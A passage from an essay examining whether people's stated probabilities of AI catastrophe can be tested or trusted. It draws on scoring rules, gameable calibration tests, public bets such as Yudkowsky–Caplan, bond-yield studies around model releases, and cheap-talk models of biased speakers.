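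The derivation also assumes that she cares only about her expected score, which is often untrue in competitions. If only the top scorer wins a prize, a forecaster may do better with an extreme number than with an honest one, because an extreme forecast that turns out right outscores more moderate ones. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proposes awarding the single prize by a lottery designed to make honest forecasting the best strategy.

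Some platforms have used the wrong scoring formula. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. In some situations, a person with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a probability much higher than they believed. The company behind the site recruited superforecasters from the site's top 2%, so the flaw may have influenced who earned that title.

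### When only survivors can collect

Turn the quadratic loss into a reward by subtracting it from one. The forecaster now gets 1−r² if the event doesn't happen and 1−(1−r)² if it does. If the event is human extinction, she will never enjoy the second reward, so all she can look forward to is

(1−p)(1−r²)

This is largest at r = 0, whatever her credence. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance expects 0.375 from reporting honestly and 0.5 from reporting zero. Someone nearly certain of extinction therefore has the same reason to report zero as someone who finds the idea absurd.

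Changing the payment formula won't help. Suppose the organiser pays survivors f(r), where r is the reported probability and f is any formula. A forecaster whose credence in catastrophe is p then expects (1−p)f(r). The forecaster's credence scales this amount but doesn't affect which report maximises it. The organiser can choose a formula that makes everyone say 0%, 7% or 100%, but she can't make their answers depend on what they believe. To do that, she must pay them before the event or score them against something other than the outcome, such as other forecasters' answers.

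Forecasters on Metaculus compete for points rather than money, but points would also be useless to them if they died in a catastrophe, so they have an incentive to understate the risk. A contributor to the discussion of *some global catastrophic risk estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that such incentives might have some effect on questions with short time horizons. The contributor was also reluctant to discuss them in public, since forecasters who believe that others are gaming the score may stop being honest themselves. A listener can't tell whether a low number on such a question comes from a sincere sceptic or from someone trying to collect points.

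The distortion shrinks when forecasters can expect to survive. Suppose that after the catastrophe the reward would be worth only a fraction s of its usual value to the forecaster, because she might be dead or have more urgent concerns than a prize. Under the quadratic rule, her best report is then

r = sp / (sp + 1 − p)

If a catastrophe killed about a tenth of humanity and the survivors valued the prize as before, s would be 0.9, and a forecaster with a credence of 10% would do best to report 9.1%. If half of humanity died, she would do best to report 5.3%. An organiser who knew s could correct for it by paying more after a catastrophe, but forecasters will also disagree about s.

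Survivable disasters also leave people who can check the forecast, and small ones happen often enough to count. But small disasters are a poor guide to the largest. Researchers compiled data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls follow a regular curve. When titotal extends the curve to the death of everyone, the probability comes out at 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal warns against taking this number very seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight bend in the curve could make the probability a thousand times smaller.

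Scoring forecasters on the disasters that do occur wouldn't test the most important part of their forecast, the probability of extinction, even if they gave a probability for each possible death toll. Proper scoring rules cannot assess the tails of a distribution, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out, and extinction is at the very end of the tail.

### Warnings that prevent the disaster

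A forecast can also change the outcome. If Ben's 60% forecast frightens governments into restricting AI and everyone survives, he may still have been right about what would have happened if they had ignored him.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) imagine a war between great powers in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. They write that foreseeing it a decade ahead would be impressive, but that it would be poor form to celebrate anticipating "an avertable train-wreck". They want forecasting tournaments to help people prevent such disasters, but if a forecaster helps to prevent a war, the usual scoring will make her look as if she had overestimated the risk.

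A sincere forecaster's credence can change a lot after she publishes it, even if she learns nothing new about AI. In an invented example, Clara thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is 40% if governments do nothing new and 5% if they act. She initially gives them a 20% chance of acting, so her overall credence is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%. She publishes this number, newspapers report it, and the chance of action rises to 80%. Her overall credence is now 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

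Clara could try to allow for her own influence. If the chance of action were always twice the probability she announced, she could announce 23.5%. Action would then be 47% likely, and the overall probability of catastrophe would be about 23.5%, so her number would still be right after people heard it. But nobody knows how governments will react to a number, and public speakers seldom explain whether they have tried to allow for their own influence.

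Clara would be clearer if she stated her conditional forecast, a 40% chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing. But if governments act, nobody can ever check that forecast. Survival would then be only weak evidence about her views. It would favour a sceptic who gives 1% whatever governments do by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1, and would count only against the 5% she gives if governments act.

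A reassuring forecast can also make itself wrong. If an executive's estimate of 1% persuades his company to drop precautions it would otherwise have taken, the risk may rise above 1% as a result.

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, forecasters can say their warnings prevented it, but this excuse is sometimes too convenient. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Philip Tetlock's findings on ten-year forecasts by pundits between 1985 and 2005. The pundits he calls doomsters gave probabilities of 70% to bleak scenarios that happened 12% of the time. They might say that people had listened to them. But the boomsters gave 65% to rosy scenarios that happened only 15% of the time, and presumably nobody was trying to prevent those, such as by keeping the Dow Jones below 36,000. Both groups missed by about as much, so overconfidence seems a better explanation for both.

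### Passing a test without knowing anything

Tetlock had many forecasts from these pundits, so he could show that they were overconfident. But a tester who checks calibration can't always tell an expert from a charlatan, no matter how many outcomes are available.

Foster and Hart (2023) describe an extreme case in which two perfectly calibrated forecasters differ in accuracy. It rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while the other says 50% every day. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. In a similar example from Foster and Vohra, a forecaster says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one. He is badly calibrated by comparison, since it always rains when he says 90%. But his Brier score is 0.01, and his forecasts are more useful than a constant 50% to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

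The Brier score separates these forecasters because it is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster sorts wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart therefore recommend, in *Calibeating*, using the Brier score and not calibration alone to identify expertise.

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still become calibrated, whatever the weather does, if he can randomise his forecasts. Always saying 50% may not work, because it may rain on four days out of five. They treat the problem as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, she can work out what he will say and keep him from being calibrated, for instance by sending rain whenever he says less than 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. Randomising helps because she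 then has to set the weather without knowing which number he will announce.

Their later survey sketches a proof. If the opponent has to reveal her strategy, including the odds of any dice she uses, the forecaster can calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest percent, and be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run. So he has a good reply to every strategy. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, then implies that he has a single randomised strategy that works about as well against all of them, even if she reveals nothing.

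A forecaster who follows this strategy isn't reporting his credences. He may say 70% today only because a random draw came out that way. If he knew how the tester would judge him, his perfect calibration doesn't prove that he was sincere or knowledgeable. Measuring calibration with another formula wouldn't help, because Foster and Hart show that forecasts calibrated under the quadratic rule are also calibrated under every bounded proper rule.

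*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extends the problem beyond calibration. It begins with a tester who compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass by saying 100% when his average forecast has been too low, 0% when it has been too high, and 50% when it matches. This keeps his average close to the share of rainy days.

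Their theorem covers any test that meets two conditions, not just tests that look as easy to fool as that one. The tester must be unlikely to reject a person who reports the true probabilities, whatever process produces the outcomes. She must also judge only by the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way. If she wrongly rejects true experts at most 5% of the time, an ignorant forecaster who knows her test and randomises his forecasts can keep his own chance of rejection barely above 5%. He can do this whatever the outcomes are and however much data she collects.

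The reason is easiest to see when the tester has only one outcome, as with extinction. To keep her error rate at 5%, she may reject a forecaster only if he gave the actual outcome a probability of 5% or less. If humanity survived, she could reject someone who had put the probability of extinction at 99%, but not Ben, who said 60%, or even someone who said 94%.

In practice, few pundits game their calibration scores. The strategies for doing so need a long series of questions that resolve quickly, and Tetlock's pundits evidently weren't using them. A bad calibration record therefore still counts against a forecaster, but a good record on nearer-term questions is weaker evidence than it looks if he knew people would check only his calibration.

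### Tests that are harder to game

A tester can avoid the theorem's result by demanding more than a forecast each day. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) have the expert provide a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every day after every possible history. The tester can then use predictions that are conditional on events that haven't happened yet, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after". They construct a test that has zero probability of rejecting the true theory and that no ignorant expert can be sure of passing. They don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, and related tests may take an extremely long time to catch one. The test would also be hard to apply to most people who state a p(doom), because they have only one number, not a complete theory.

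Another solution is to assume something about the world in advance. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) covers cases where the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. In such cases, the tester needs only the daily forecasts. But it would be strange to assume this about successive decades of AI development.

The charlatan's strategy may also be too hard to compute. Fortnow and Vohra devised a test, which Foster and Vohra describe, in which the outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster who knew nothing about the outcomes in advance could be sure of passing only if he could factor such numbers efficiently, and there is no known practical method for doing that on ordinary computers.

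It is often more practical to compare several forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart proposed that a tester check each expert's calibration for every combination of forecasts that the others make. For instance, it can't rain both 10% and 60% of the time on the days when Anna says 10% and Ben says 60%. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), an expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, and if such an expert takes part, a charlatan can pass only under a set of processes that is "small" in a technical sense. But if none of the forecasters knows the true probabilities, they may be able to pass a comparative test together, and listeners can't assume that anyone knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe.

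A tester can also ask experts to accept a penalty. Suppose she offers $1,000 for a theory and charges $10,000 if her test rejects it, and the test wrongly rejects a true expert 5% of the time. A true expert expects to gain $1,000 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $500, so he signs. A charlatan who can game the test expects about the same and signs too. If he can't game it, he may face a 95% chance of rejection in the worst case, for an expected loss of $8,500. Olszewski and Sandroni show that a charlatan who judges the offer by its worst case will decline, though they admit that a less pessimistic one might take the risk. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) likewise replaces the pass mark with a contract whose payments depend on the outcome, and judges experts by whether they will sign it. But if an expert puts the probability of extinction at zero, only extinction could prove him wrong, and the tester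 could not then collect the penalty. A charlatan could therefore sign with that forecast and lose nothing.

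## Can bets and market prices reveal the credence?

Two people can bet on extinction if the doubter pays first, even though no tester could collect a penalty afterward. The person who expects extinction can spend the money in the meantime, but must repay a larger sum if the world survives.

Suppose a pessimist receives X now and owes Y at some later date. Let d be the value to her today of a dollar at that date, assuming she is alive to use it. If her credence in a catastrophe before then is p, she expects the repayment to cost her (1−p)dY in today's money, and she gains from the bet if X is larger. So if she cares only about the money and doesn't mind risk, accepting the bet shows that

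p > 1 − X/(dY)

### The bet between Yudkowsky and Caplan

Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in January 2017. Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligent AI is likely to kill everyone, and Caplan finds the worry fanciful. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world by then. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

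If Yudkowsky valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, accepting the bet would show that his credence was above 50%. But most people would rather have money sooner. If he discounted future money at 2% a year after inflation, a dollar thirteen years away would be worth 77 cents to him, and the minimum credence would drop to 35%. At 5% a year, it would drop to 6%.

The minimum disappears at an interest rate of about 5.5%, because $100 grows to $200 in thirteen years anyway. Caplan noticed this and described the bet as primarily a wager that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%. Someone who could only borrow at 5.5% or more should take his $100 even if they are certain that AI is harmless, because the bet gives them a cheap loan. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan.

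Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against a computer program winning at Go and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky jokingly explained their bet as a way to exploit Caplan's luck by getting him to bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

In 2026, Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports a pause in AI development, accepted a similar bet. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Caplan thinks this is a much better deal for him than the first, since he will double his money in under four years. It's also better evidence of the pessimist's credence, because interest explains less of the repayment:

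| Real discount rate | Minimum credence, Yudkowsky (13 years) | Minimum credence, Colbourn (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | none | 27% |

A person who cared only about the money and had no fear of catastrophe would need a discount rate of about 19% to take Colbourn's side of the bet. That is high, but some people borrow at such rates.

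### Other reasons to accept or refuse

Colbourn had already made a larger bet, and the formula leaves out much of his reasoning for it. In 2024, another donor gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. In return, Colbourn agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. At a zero discount rate, this implies a credence above 50%. But Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after the deadline, so he put the chance of not having to repay a little below 50%.

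He had several other reasons to accept. Banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was irregular, and he was paying about 10% on loans backed by cryptocurrency. He expected his investments to more than double before repayment was due, which would make the bet profitable for him even if there were no risk of extinction. He thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. He said his main motive was to show how serious he was.

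That last motive makes it harder to treat the bet as evidence. A costly signal is an act that costs less for someone who holds a belief than for someone who pretends to hold it. Yudkowsky's bet barely qualifies. At a 2% discount rate, a person who gave doom no chance would expect to lose about $55 in today's money by taking his side, while a person with a credence of 50% would expect to gain about $23. An insincere campaigner would happily pay $55 for the publicity. For the €10,000 bet, the same calculation gives a person who thinks doom has no chance an expected loss of about €8,600. That makes the bet more persuasive, though a rich person or a well-funded organisation could still easily afford the loss.

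The risk of default also matters. Ted Sanders, a reader of Caplan's post, thought the most important question was whether both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it in 2030. If Yudkowsky privately thought he was only 80% likely to repay after surviving, the minimum credence at a 2% discount rate would fall from 35% to 19%. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on his views about AI, since someone who expects the world to end has less reason to save.

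Collateral would protect the optimist, but it can make the bet pointless for the pessimist. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the catastrophe than if he had never bet. He could instead pledge his house and keep living in it, but he had heard that a court might not enforce the contract. He offered to bet up to $250,000, and several people volunteered to take the other side, one for a six-figure sum. He was still looking for a way to guarantee payment, and would have preferred an opponent who thought the worry was nonsense.

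People who refuse to bet may still believe in the danger. A pessimist with savings doesn't need Caplan's money, because she can spend her retirement fund. Others find the subject too distasteful to bet on. Mark Bahner, commenting on the 2017 bet, said he probably wouldn't take the pessimist's side even after AI had killed its first million people, because "It's just too depressing."

Caplan argues that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to. This is a fair challenge to someone who sees a 50% chance of doom within four years, since any loan below about 19% annual interest would look attractive to them. It has little force against Hubinger's "above 10%" within a decade. A 10% chance of never repaying a ten-year loan is worth about one percentage point of interest a year, much less than the extra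 interest most people pay to borrow without collateral. Ordinary loans also require monthly payments from the start, so the borrower repays much of the money before the end. And many pessimists are trying to prevent the catastrophe, so they have reason to avoid being bankrupt if they succeed.

Caplan's side of the bet is no better as evidence of a low credence. If he discounted at 2% a year and was sure of repayment, paying $100 shows only that his credence in doom was below 35%. Someone with a credence of 20% could sensibly have made the same bet. To show a credence below 1%, he would have had to pay about $153 for the same promise of $200, in effect lending Yudkowsky money at just over 2% interest.

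Bets can also concern events that leave people alive to collect. A commenter on Caplan's post reports paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept if he thinks this outcome is less than 1% likely. He could think so because he expects such an AI to kill everyone, or because he doubts anyone will build it. If he thought there was a 50% chance of someone building it, his credence in surviving it would have to be below 2%. We can therefore infer something about his conditional credence from the bet only if we already know how likely he thinks it is that someone will build such an AI.

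In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a wager on whether AI will do anything dramatic by the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if it does. He was undecided about whether the changes would be dramatically good or bad, and the bet was designed to cover both. The bet tests how much he expects AI to change the world, and someone with a p(doom) of zero could take his side as readily as someone who expected disaster.

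### Why a market on extinction fails

Even a market with thousands of traders, rather than two men betting $100, wouldn't reveal the probability of extinction. Suppose an exchange sells one share that pays $100 in ten years if AI has killed everyone, and another that pays $100 if it hasn't. The extinction share is worth nothing, since nobody could collect on it, and the price of the survival share doesn't give the probability either.

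Suppose every trader has a credence of 40% in extinction, and a government bond paying $100 on the same date sells for $50. The survival share pays out whenever anyone is around to redeem the bond so, leaving aside the risk of default, it must also sell for about $50. If it sold for $30, traders would buy it and sell bonds until the two prices matched. Someone comparing them would conclude that survival was certain.

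*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) gives a general version of this result. The ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on beliefs about the worlds in which people will still value the payment, so the probability traders assign to extinction does not affect it.

Their fear does affect the price of the bond. If the traders' credence in extinction fell from 40% to 1%, and nothing else changed, both the bond and the survival share would rise from $50 to about $82. Fear of extinction would therefore show up in long-term interest rates, which reflect how much people will pay today for money in the distant future.

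### Doom and boom both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. Chow and colleagues gave an example in a January 2023 post. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If you borrow $10 at no interest, you expect to repay only $5, so you would want to borrow. You would be indifferent only if you had to repay $20, an interest rate of 100%. If everyone thought this way, many people would borrow and few would save, so rates would rise.

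Expecting to be rich has the same effect. If you will have ten times as much money next year, an extra dollar will matter less to you then than it does now, so you have little reason to save. Economists combine both effects in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of people's consumption. σ measures how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living to one that varies. ρ measures how much they discount the future for other reasons, including the chance that they will die. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

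Under the rule, if every investor shared Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, or roughly 1% a year, the ten-year real rate would be about one percentage point higher. A 1% chance over the decade would add a tenth of a point. Chow and colleagues report that the 30-year real rate in the United States rose by two points during 2022, which they attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Because real rates move that much for other reasons, nobody could tell from them whether investors gave extinction a 1% or a 10% chance.

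The post combines the rule with forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, who gave transformative AI roughly a 2% to 4% chance of arriving in each year. If AI, once it arrives, has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year, the predicted 30-year real rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if such AI were never coming. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Very short timelines would be easier to detect in interest rates. With a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027, the predicted rate would be 13 percentage points higher than without it. Chow and colleagues conclude that investors were giving very little weight to such early dates.

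But the model is almost useless for measuring p(doom). Raising the chance that AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. An investor who expects 30% growth has nearly as little use for extra money in thirty years as one who expects to be dead by then, so we couldn't tell from a sharp rise in rates whether investors expected rapid growth or catastrophe.

Low rates are more informative because they should count against expectations of both faster growth and extinction. How much they count depends on whether the theory is right, and the evidence for it is stronger on growth than on extinction. Chow and colleagues find that higher real rates predict faster growth, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries, and they get similar results with professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They found essentially no direct evidence on extinction,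 so they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But people who fear a catastrophe that most would survive save for the hard times, which pushes interest rates down. So a fear that AI will kill a tenth of humanity could lower rates, while a fear that it will kill everyone raises them.

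Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions the growth half, arguing that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth mainly meant new products that nobody can buy yet, such as a cure for ageing, people might save more to afford them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which people differ. In his main scenarios, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If he is right, low rates don't show that investors doubt AI will transform the economy.

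Finally, the theory needs traders who can profit from correcting a wrong price. A trader who expects rates to rise can sell borrowed bonds and buy them back later at a lower price, but she makes money only if other investors come to share her view while she is still alive. Chow and colleagues accept that this trade fails if AI kills everyone before the market reacts, but point out that she could still gain by borrowing to spend now. But she can't borrow for thirty years at the rate the US government pays. A few pessimists with ordinary savings will hardly affect the price, however sure they are.

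### Bond yields when new models come out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it may be easier to learn from how rates change when there is news about AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that even Federal Reserve policymakers debate how AI will affect the economy's underlying interest rate, and that one governor thought tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing it strongly downwards. Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect by looking at bond yields, the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices, around the dates when companies released major models.

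The first version of their paper covered 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. The version of July 2026 covers 30, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. (MIT Sloan's article has bond prices falling, which is the wrong way round, since a bond's price rises when its yield falls.)

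To test whether the falls in yields could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared them with the changes around 5,000 random sets of dates, with the same number in each year. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce falls this large about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond. Over 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%. A different test, which shifts the series of yields forwards and backwards in time, gave weaker results of 8% and 15%.

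Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later. It moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases with earlier forecasts, and chance would produce such falls less than 1% of the time in the shorter window. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. The pattern held when they left out any single date, including the release of GPT-4, which came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

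The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite if faster progress makes investors expect either catastrophe or an economic boom. Taken at face value, the falls mean that investors reacted to good news about AI by expecting less growth, or by thinking an extreme outcome (extinction, or an abundance so great that money has no use) less likely. In a simple model, if changed beliefs about extreme outcomes fully explained the falls, the average release would have cut the annual probability investors assign to such outcomes by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over all 30 releases.

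I find that very hard to believe. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would need to have started with a credence of at least 2.93% a year, or about 26% over a decade, and then lost most of that worry during the three years when AI improved fastest. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call their estimates surprisingly large. They also found that the price of ordinary government bonds changed relative to that of inflation-linked bonds that pay on the same date, which a changing fear of extinction couldn't cause by itself.

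Other explanations don't involve catastrophe. In Maresca's model, the gains from AI go to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer. The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and that they save much of the gain. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) proposes that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring against an American default, which counts somewhat against this idea.

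Daniel Björkegren extended the method in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. The rise could be explained by fear of catastrophe, since nobody can recall a model once it is public, or by a belief that open models will spread the economic gains more widely.

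The bond studies are decent evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but poor evidence of how likely investors think AI is to kill them. Even a perfect measure would give roughly a wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs. If that average were 0.1%, Hubinger could still sincerely believe 10% and think the investors were wrong. To learn about his credence from markets, we would need to know what he trades himself. Chow and colleagues give one example of a speaker who has disclosed a trade of his own. Paul Christiano, who put the probability of an AI takeover at roughly 20%, has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds, a position that pays off if interest rates rise. The trade suggests that he meant what he said about AI arriving soon, but he would also profit if rates rose because investors expected an economic boom.

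## What do a speaker's interests and conduct reveal?

Few people who state a p(doom) disclose their bets or trades. Listeners more often know who employs the speaker, what the speaker gains if people believe the number, and whether the speaker has kept building AI. That gain matters because a stated probability is usually cheap talk, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot verify.

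### How much can a biased speaker convey?

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a biased speaker can often still credibly convey a rough version of what he believes. A listener can then learn something from him without taking his exact words at face value.

Suppose a campaigner is talking to a minister about AI. As far as she knows, his credence in catastrophe is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She wants her precautions to fit his credence. He wants them to fit a number 0.1 higher, perhaps because he thinks governments always do too little, and she knows about this bias. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the precautions she takes and the ones that person wanted.

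He can't simply tell her his credence. If she took his word for it, he would say 0.3 when he believed 0.2, and if she learned to subtract 0.1, he would say 0.4. But he may be able to tell her honestly whether his credence is low or high. Call the border between low and high c. When he says "low", her best guess is the middle of the lower range, c/2, and when he says "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (1+c)/2. At the border he must have no preference between the two messages, since otherwise he would lie whenever his credence was just to one side of it. If his bias is b, he wants her to act on c + b, so that number must lie halfway between her two guesses:

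c + b = (c/2 + (1+c)/2) / 2

This gives

c = 0.5 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the border is at 0.3. The minister acts on 0.15 when she hears "below 0.3" and on 0.65 when she hears "above 0.3". A campaigner with a credence of 0.29 wants her to act on 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below 0.3".

The campaigner can't do better by adding a third message. The same reasoning shows that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Two ranges, 0.3 and 0.7 wide, fit between 0 and 1, but three would need a total width of more than 1.2. As the bias grows, the border between the two ranges moves down, reaching zero when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or any larger one, the campaigner says "high" whatever he believes, and the minister learns nothing.

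This also hurts the campaigner. If his credence is 0.95, he cannot get the listener to act on a probability above 0.65, because she knows he would also say "high" if his credence were 0.31.

If an executive wants the minister to act as if the risk were 0.1 lower, the border moves to 0.7. When he says "below 0.7", she acts on 0.35, because his credence could be anywhere in that range. She would learn much more from "above 0.7", which leaves a narrower range. Listeners should therefore give the most weight to a campaigner's admission that a risk is small or an executive's admission that it is large.

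Public arguments about AI often concern a narrower range than 0 to 1, so a smaller bias can make a speaker's statement worthless. If the minister already knew that the speaker's credence was between 0 and 20%, a bias of five percentage points would be enough, and she couldn't learn from him whether he believed 2% or 15%.

The model is harsh because it assumes that the speaker doesn't mind lying and never has to face colleagues who know what he really thinks. It also assumes that the listener knows which way the speaker leans. In autumn 2026, commentators disagreed about which way even a single company's employees leaned.

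### Do warnings of extinction sell AI?

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could cause extinction. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both aiming for trillion-dollar share sales. But he doesn't accuse Coxon or Amodei of lying. He thinks the risks can be real, and that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

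The marketing charge in this form has no bearing on sincerity. A man who shouts "that dog bites!" outside a shop selling guard dogs may help the shop's sales even if he is shouting because the dog bit him. A critic would have to show that he wanted to help the shop to cast doubt on his sincerity.

It isn't clear that the warnings help AI companies. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the ones he describes show it organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If the companies thought warnings of extinction attracted customers, they could have put them in the commercials. Investors may react differently, but Serazio's argument about them rests on what their money must be paying for, rather than on any measurement of how they respond to warnings.

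In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects as "clearly false" three stronger charges that AI companies exaggerate the danger on purpose. One is that danger makes their product look capable. Another is that talk of extinction distracts the press from problems such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, which here means that companies frighten governments into trusting AI only to a few large, well-connected firms.

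He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. More than half of the respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey, most of them academics, gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. This is good evidence that people can say 10% without a commercial motive, so a listener doesn't need such a motive to explain why an Anthropic employee says it.

But "just as worried" goes beyond the evidence, because a survey of mostly academic researchers can't show how their worry compares with that of the companies' staff. Alexander also counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he left in 2023 to warn about AI. The former employees on Alexander's list are there because they raised the alarm, so they can't show how common alarm is among former employees. More fundamentally, a cynical company could sensibly repeat what academics sincerely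 believe.

Alexander's evidence about timing is harder to explain away. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he discussed at length with Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the danger of superintelligence. In a 2017 interview, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he was already worried about an arms race between AI developers. He can't have said either thing to raise the price of Anthropic's shares. However, these statements show only that he was worried, not that his credence was 25% then or is now. His interests could have changed the number since then, or how often he mentions it.

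The same test applies to people who dismiss the risk. Alexander points out that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun dismissed the danger before he had that company, which suggests that the company didn't cause his opinion. But at the time he worked at Meta, which was also building AI, so his record is weaker evidence than Amodei's that his interests didn't shape his opinion.

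Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". The technology newsletter Big Technology notes that politicians have used the warnings to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations, and concludes that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". There is some evidence of harm to the companies. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a share sale in 2026 inadvisable and gave concerns about AI safety as the main reason. Globes leaves open whether Coxon's resignation caused the delay or only prompted Altman to announce one he had already planned. Anthropic was still going ahead with its own sale.

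This makes it unlikely that Anthropic asked Hubinger to write his post, but it is weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company might welcome some harm to its industry if its rivals suffered more. Suppose new safety rules cost every AI developer $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year, but it would force a company that brings in $50 million to close.

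A better test of regulatory capture is which rules a company asks for. An expensive licence for every developer would protect the leaders from small competitors. Amodei has instead called for slowing down the most advanced work, which would first restrict companies like his own. This counts against regulatory capture, though not decisively, since a company that is ahead may also want everyone to stay where they are.

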